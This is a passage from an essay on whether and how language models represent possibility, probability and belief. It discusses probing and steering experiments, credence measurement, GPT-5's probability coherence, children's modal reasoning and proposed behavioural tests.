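A vector that separates possible from impossible events might instead measure something that usually goes with possibility, such as whether a sentence makes sense. Lepori and colleagues therefore compared the vectors' scores with human ratings of the same sentences. Scores from the vector that separates probable from improbable events mostly matched people's ratings of how likely the events were. Scores from the vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events matched ratings of how easy the sentences were to picture.

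The vector for improbable and impossible events, which bears most directly on the difference between "unlikely" and "can't happen", was harder to interpret. Its scores were related to how likely the event was, how easy it was to imagine, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. The vector may therefore combine several imperfect signs of impossibility rather than represent the distinction itself.

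Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors match human disagreement. They gave each sentence three scores, one from each of three vectors, and fitted a statistical model that predicts what share of people will put the sentence in each category. They always made the prediction for a sentence from a model fitted to the others. For comparison, they did the same with string probabilities. Their examples from Gemma 2 9B include these, where each number is the share of people who call the event possible, or a prediction of that share:

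| Someone is about to... | people | predicted from vectors | predicted from string probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

String probability hardly distinguishes five hours from five years. The values from the vectors fall from case to case, as people's answers do, though the last value is too high. Lepori and colleagues chose these examples, but the vectors also predicted human judgements better overall than string probabilities did on the three datasets the researchers used.

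The 0.53 for staying awake for five days means that about half the participants called it possible and half didn't. Each of them may have been quite sure, so the figure isn't a degree of possibility in Dubois and Prade's sense. It also measures opinion rather than fact, since people have stayed awake longer than that. A vector that predicts these answers well has captured what people consider possible, including their mistakes.

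A probe can find a pattern in the activations that has no effect on the output, so Lepori and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information. They used a technique called steering, adding multiples of the vectors to the activations of two models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake", and with the one for inconceivable events it produced "smile" and "good thing".

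Other results were less convincing. When steered towards the impossible, the same model generated a suggestion to measure furniture with a laser, which works well. Llama 3.2 3B, steered towards the inconceivable, still generated a suggestion to hit a ball with a bat. Lepori and colleagues also measured the new text's probability under the unsteered model. It was highest for text generated without steering, lower with the improbable vector, and lowest with the inconceivable vector.

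That order fits their interpretation, but any large disturbance to a network can make its text less probable. The experiment used only an undisturbed model for comparison, so it doesn't show how large an effect a random vector of the same length would have had. Lepori and colleagues reasonably describe the evidence as preliminary. Even if better experiments confirm that the vectors affect the output, we would need further criteria to decide whether the model believes that an event is impossible.

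### Children and the order of learning

Young children also have trouble with this distinction. In a 2007 study, Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey found that these children often say improbable events are impossible. Older children and adults are more willing to accept that such events could happen.

Lepori and colleagues found a similar order of difficulty when they tested copies of OLMo 2 7B saved at different stages of training. The model first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. They found the same order when they compared smaller models with larger ones, and earlier layers with later layers of the same network.

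The resemblance may mean little, because many learning systems acquire broad distinctions before fine ones, and a teacher who designed a course on possibility would probably use the same order. Children and models also differ in their typical mistakes. Children judge improbable events to be impossible, while the base models in Michaelov and colleagues' test ranked an impossible event above a possible one because its wording suited the topic.

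Children may reject an event because they can't imagine how it would happen. Lepori and colleagues suggest that imagination could also help adults separate the impossible from the inconceivable, since the ease of picturing a sentence correlated with their vector for that distinction. Testing this hypothesis would require an experiment on people, because a correlation in a language model can't confirm it.

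### Reasoning with "might" and "must"

Sorting events is different from reasoning about what remains possible. Suppose Nora knows that her key is in her coat or her bag but hasn't looked in either. Consider this argument:

1. If the key isn't in the coat, it must be in the bag.
2. It is not the case that the key must be in the bag.
3. Therefore, the key is in the coat.

Both premises are true given what Nora knows. The second is true because the key might be in the coat. But the conclusion doesn't follow, since the key might equally be in the bag.

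The argument looks valid. Without "must", the premises would be "if the key isn't in the coat, it's in the bag" and "the key isn't in the bag", and the conclusion would follow. With "must", the second premise means only that, given Nora's information, the key might not be in the bag. A reasoner who treats "must" as mere emphasis will accept the invalid argument.

In 2024 Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested 29 language models on inferences with "if", "might" and "must". All the models made some basic mistakes, and even the best gave logically inconsistent answers across different problems. The models made fewer errors when asked to reason step by step.

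This kind of test asks the model to judge an argument instead of predicting a plausible last word, which avoids one problem with string probabilities. But familiar wording can influence the model's answer. Yixuan Wang and Freda Shi examined this in 2025 with arguments in ordinary and modal logic. They found that the probability of an argument's wording helps predict how well a model does, but its logical form also matters. People performed like the models in some respects but not in others.

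These results are probably a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026. Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, and step-by-step reasoning already helped in 2024. The experiments on everyday events also used fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters in Michaelov and colleagues' study and 13 billion in Lepori and colleagues' study. Repeating these experiments on leading commercial systems would be difficult, because outside researchers usually can't inspect those systems' activations. They can ask a system whether medication could discover a cure, but a correct answer wouldn't show whether the system's string probabilities still favour "medication" over "guest".

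## When does a learned system believe something?

If a commercial language model answers "no" when someone asks whether medication could provide a cure, the answer alone doesn't show that the model believes it couldn't. Researchers could also check the probability the model assigns to the word "no", or look for a record of the claim in its activations. They already use all three kinds of evidence to measure how confident language models are, and the results can conflict.

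### Three ways to read a credence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One way to measure a model's confidence is to enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of the token "True".

Suppose a network is asked whether a claim is true, and it gives "True" a probability of 0.75, "False" 0.15, and other tokens, such as "Yes", the remaining 0.1. Its credence in the claim could be 0.75, or 0.75/0.9 (about 0.83) if we ignore the other tokens, or something higher if "Yes" counts as agreement. The network's output doesn't settle which is right, because it gives probabilities to tokens, and a credence is in a proposition. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this an intractable "bridging problem" in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*. "Intractable"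 may be too strong, since researchers could average over many wordings of the question, but they would still need a reason to think the average is a credence.

Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. But the program draws the tokens of its answer at random, so it might generate "95%" on one run and "80%" on the next. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence, though a hundred reports that cluster around 95% might be better evidence. The same is true of people, whose reports also vary a little.

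Researchers also ask the factual question many times and count the answers. For one-word answers, this only estimates the token probabilities, because the program draws its answers from them, though Keeling and Street treat it as a separate technique. The result also depends on the sampling settings. If "True" has probability 0.75 and "False" has 0.25, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "True" answers to 90 per cent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 63 per cent. Top-p sampling with p = 0.7 makes every answer "True". Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and no truncation. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies should reflect a credence.

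In the third method, researchers train a probe on a network's activations for sentences they have labelled true or false, then apply it to the activations for the sentence about Fincher. The probe's output measures how closely those activations resemble the ones for true sentences in its training set.

A model could give "True" a probability of 0.75, generate "99%" when asked for its confidence, and have activations that a probe scores at 0.6. These figures could differ because, for instance, human raters preferred confident answers during training, which raised the stated figure more than the others. At most one of the three can match the model's credence, if it has one, and if it has none, each may still accurately measure something else.

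### Are the stated probabilities coherent?

One way to check a set of readings is to see whether they obey the rules of probability. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) did this in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* for the probabilities stated by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. They used a questionnaire that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. It asked for 78 probabilities, such as the probability that Joe Biden would win Ohio, or that Donald Trump would win both Ohio and Missouri.

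GPT-5 answered the questionnaire once for each of the 553 people, producing 43,134 probabilities. Each prompt included the person's age, gender, education and home state, and an instruction to respond as if the election result were still unknown.

| | people | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| average error in the total for "Trump wins" and "Biden wins" in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| average error in the total for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
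| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

Both totals should be 1. The last two rows show how often the answers wrongly rated "A and B" as more probable than one or both of the events, which is the conjunction fallacy, and how often they wrongly rated "A or B" as less probable than one or both. People rated "A and B" above both events in 37 per cent of their conjunction fallacies, compared with only 0.5 per cent for GPT-5.

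The near-perfect totals in the first row are less impressive because GPT-5 could have produced them by subtraction. Its prompt included its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave Trump's probability in Ohio, any answer it had already given for Biden there was in the prompt, and it could subtract that from 100. The people also had these questions close together, and their totals were still off by about 25 points on average, so GPT-5 did do better. But asking each question in a new conversation would be a harder test of whether its probabilities agree.

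In GPT-5's answers, the average sizes of the "and" errors and the "or" errors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both. It could be the addition rule, which says that the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as the probabilities of A and B. GPT-5's average figures for Trump imply about 68 per cent in Ohio and 91 per cent in Missouri. If it then gave 72 per cent for both states, which is 4 points above Ohio alone, the addition rule would make "at least one of them" 68 + 91 − 72 = 87 per cent, which is 4 points below Missouri alone. A system that followed this rule exactly would always make the two errors together and by the same amount.

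Even when a model's reports are coherent, the credences they express may not be its own. The prompt asked GPT-5 to answer as a particular person, such as a 54-year-old woman in Ohio. A perfect imitation would have included her mistakes, and the numbers would have been estimates of her credences. Keeling and Street quote a similar warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could give well-calibrated probabilities just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

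### What should a belief look like inside a network?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that researchers should look for beliefs in a language model's activations because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on it. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. But researchers can read every number inside the network, change any of them, and restart the network from the same state, which they can't do with a person.

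Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: it should mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Beliefs can be false, but a representation that was no guide to the truth wouldn't help explain the model's success.
- Coherence: it should be roughly consistent and should also cover compound sentences. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value.
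- Uniformity: one method of reading it should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

An earlier experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann shows why a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish that a system believes something. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that seemed good at telling true sentences from false ones, but their data contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original data, perhaps whether a sentence resembled a statement in an encyclopedia.

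A team led by Collin Burns had looked for a coherent pattern instead of using labels, but that method also proved fragile. Many properties besides truth are roughly coherent, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Later probes have done better. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a clear pattern for truth in larger models and could change how a model treated a statement by altering its activations. In another study, Bürger and colleagues found two such patterns, one that tracks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

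A combination of two patterns could explain the earlier failure. Suppose the general pattern is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the second pattern is the same for ordinary sentences but has the opposite sign for negated ones. A probe that adds the two gets +2 or −2 for ordinary sentences and classifies them all correctly. For negated sentences the sum is always zero, so the probe does no better than chance. A probe that uses only the general pattern classifies both kinds correctly.

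Truth probes test whether a network represents a sentence as true or false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues that comes closer to finding a credence. Shai's team trained networks on sequences from a process with hidden states. Suppose a dealer secretly switches between a fair die and a loaded one, and a network sees only the rolls. The network can best predict the next roll by tracking the probability that the loaded die is in use. Shai's team found that their networks' activations encoded such probabilities for the hidden states, along with information about the sequence beyond the next item.

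This is good evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce more than next-token probabilities. But it doesn't help us distinguish possibility from probability, because the two match when there are finitely many hidden states and every possible step has a positive probability.

### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Even a representation that met all four requirements might not convince a sceptic. According to Millière and Buckner, many sceptics consider it a category error to attribute beliefs to language models, and think people do it because the models' text sounds human. On a milder view, talk of a model's beliefs is a useful fiction. Sceptics can also point out that a model's answers may affirm a claim in one conversation and deny it in another, which makes it hard to say what the model believes.

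Keeling and Street think that scientists who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally. They consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. A probe that predicts truth better than chance shows only that the activations contain information about truth. They point out that the probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims.

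By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world. They consider five conditions from philosophical theories of representation, including that an internal state should carry information, affect behaviour and have a structure that matches what it represents. They conclude that language models meet all five.

Goldstein and Levinstein also answer three common objections. The first is that models only memorise text, to which they reply that models can handle new cases. Their reply to the second, that developers train models only to predict words, is that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. The third objection is that a system with no senses can't connect words to things. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated it in 2020 with an octopus that intercepts messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus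 learns their patterns of conversation but has never seen a tree or the catapult that one of the people invents. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus can represent, but they argue that a sufficiently capable one could form hypotheses about whatever produced the messages, just as scientists form hypotheses about things they can't see.

I find the replies to the first two objections convincing, but they show only that a network can represent the world, which is not enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

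Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in a 2025 book that Millière and Buckner discuss, arguing that language models have beliefs and intentions. They reason that people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and that by the same standards language models answer questions all the time. On their view, answering a question only makes sense for something with beliefs and intentions. A sceptic will probably deny that the model answers questions and hold that it only produces text that would be an answer if a person had written it, and the argument gives her little reason to change her mind.

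The philosopher David Chalmers takes a middle position, proposing that researchers look for "generalised" attitudes that play some of the same roles as human beliefs and desires, without first deciding whether a model has a mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system. It would take a full description of an AI system's workings, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and list the AI system's attitudes as they changed over time. More ambitious versions would also record the AI system's reasons for those attitudes and the mechanisms that produced them. Chalmers presents thought logging as a research goal and doesn't claim that anyone has built such a system.

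Anyone who built one would have to decide what to write in the log, because "credence 0.999 that the bridge is open" and "believes that the bridge is open" may not mean the same thing.

### Two systems with the same probability

Under the Lockean thesis, a reliable reading of a system's credences would be enough to work out everything it believes. If the threshold for belief is 0.99, a system with a credence of 0.999 that the bridge is open believes that it is open. On the exclusion view, we also need to show that the system treats a closed bridge as ruled out.

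Suppose two systems plan deliveries across the bridge, and every available reading of either system gives a probability of 0.001 that the bridge is closed today. The first system has the van's tank filled in case of a detour, and changes the route when the driver reports that the bridge is closed. The second system does not prepare for a closure. When the driver reports one, it records the report as an error and keeps sending vans to the bridge.

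The first system's behaviour fits its probability. If extra fuel costs €1 and being caught without it costs €5,000, the fuel saves 0.001 × €5,000 = €5 on average. If the driver reports a closure with probability 0.9 when the bridge is closed and 0.0001 when it is open, then by the ratio formula the report should raise the probability of a closure from 0.001 to about 0.9.

A Lockean can reply that the second system's real credence was always zero and the reading of 0.001 was wrong, because the system neither acts on that number nor updates from it. That seems a reasonable description of the system, which resembles Bob and his two-headed coin.

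But a third system might leave out the extra fuel and still change the route when the driver reports a closure. People usually treat their beliefs this way. They don't plan for what they have ruled out, but they can change their minds. If the system maximises its expected savings, a credence of 0.001 doesn't explain this behaviour, because the fuel would have been worth buying. A credence of zero doesn't explain it either, because the report couldn't raise it.

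A Lockean could suggest a credence of 0.0001 instead. The fuel would then save only €0.50 on average, which is less than it costs, and the report would still raise the probability of a closure to about 47 per cent, which could justify a new route. But with any credence above zero, the fuel is worth buying if being caught without it would cost enough. With a credence of 0.0001, €50,000 would be enough. So if the third system never bought the fuel, however high that cost, but still changed the route after a report, no single credence would explain both choices. A ranking function could, because giving a closure a finite rank above zero means that the system believes there is no closure but can still learn of one.

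A tester would therefore have to vary how bad each outcome is, and use reliable reports. If drivers reported a closure 1 per cent of the time when the road was open, a report would raise the probability of a closure from 0.1 per cent to only about 8 per cent, and the system could reasonably ignore it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. The third system may only accept that the bridge is open. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can detect the difference, because an accepted claim, like a believed one, can affect the output, fit with other claims and turn up across many subjects. They recommend watching how a system behaves as the evidence and the practical stakes change, because they hold that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies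 with the stakes.

That programme is sensible, but a tester would have to choose a theory of belief before interpreting the results. Suppose the third system starts buying fuel when a closure becomes more expensive. By Friedman and Duede's standard, the system only ever accepted that the bridge was open and never believed it. Williamson, however, thinks that people are less willing to rely even on their beliefs when the stakes are high, so on his account the system may have believed it.

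Herrmann and Levinstein were sceptical of relying on behaviour because language models had so little of it. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2024. Millière and Buckner describe systems that combine a language model with tools, memory and databases and pursue a goal over many steps, so the delivery test is at least practical. This report only proposes the test, and the three systems are imaginary.

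### Marking something as merely possible

A system can also leave an alternative out of its plans because it never considered that alternative. Developmental psychologists face this problem with young children, who may prepare for one outcome without having ruled out the others.

*Could It Be So?* (2020), by Susan Carey, Brian Leahy and colleagues, summarises Leahy and Carey's distinction between minimal and modal representations of possibility. Suppose a ball drops into a tube with two exits. A child with a minimal representation imagines one possibility, the ball coming out on the left, but treats it as what will happen and puts a hand there. A child with a modal representation marks "left" as merely possible, so she can also keep "right" in mind, although the two are incompatible, and put a hand under each exit.

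Questions with "can" and "have to" help to separate the two. *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* reports that most four-year-olds correctly judge that possible events can happen and impossible events can't, but wrongly judge that merely possible events have to happen. A child who simulates one outcome and checks whether anything prevents it would make exactly this mistake:

| | Can it come out on the left? | Does it have to? |
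|---|---|---|
| simulates "left" and finds nothing to prevent it | yes | yes |
| marks "left" as merely possible | yes | no |
| rules "left" out | no | no |

Psychologists still disagree about how early children can do this. *Thinking about possibilities* describes pupil-size measurements suggesting that even 14-month-olds can represent two incompatible possibilities at once. The experimenters think older children fail because they have trouble planning, not because they lack the concept. Alternatively, infants may track both possibilities without being able to reason about them explicitly.

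The distinction applies to language models because a spread of answers can come from a series of runs that each simulate only one outcome. Suppose a model controls one robotic hand for each exit, and we run it 100 times. In 50 runs it places a hand only on the left, and in the other 50 only on the right. The model prepared for only one outcome in each run, so the even split is no evidence that it ever treated both outcomes as possible, even though someone who counted its answers would report a credence of 1/2 in "left".

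The model might have learned to answer "can" and "have to" questions correctly from the many correct uses of these words in its training text, so a better test would combine the questions with the task. The model should cover both exits when the ball could come out of either, and only the open one after it learns that the other is blocked. As with the infants, a failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might represent both possibilities and still plan badly.

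The last part of a test would be to look inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a footnote that researchers pay more attention to how a model represents possibility. Millière and Buckner describe a general test for representations that combines probes with changes to the activations, as in the Othello experiments. This method has also worked for grammatical number. Lepori and colleagues' steering experiment was an early attempt to do this with kinds of event, but it didn't hold probability constant.

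To test whether a system has ruled something out, researchers would need pairs of cases with the same probability reading, such as one bridge closure that the system plans for by buying extra fuel and another that it ignores. They could look for a consistent difference in activations between the two cases, then change the activations in the first case to match the pattern in the second. If the system stopped buying extra fuel while all the readings of its credence stayed at 0.001, that would be evidence of a separate marker for what it has ruled out. If the readings fell too, the supposed marker might be another measure of probability.
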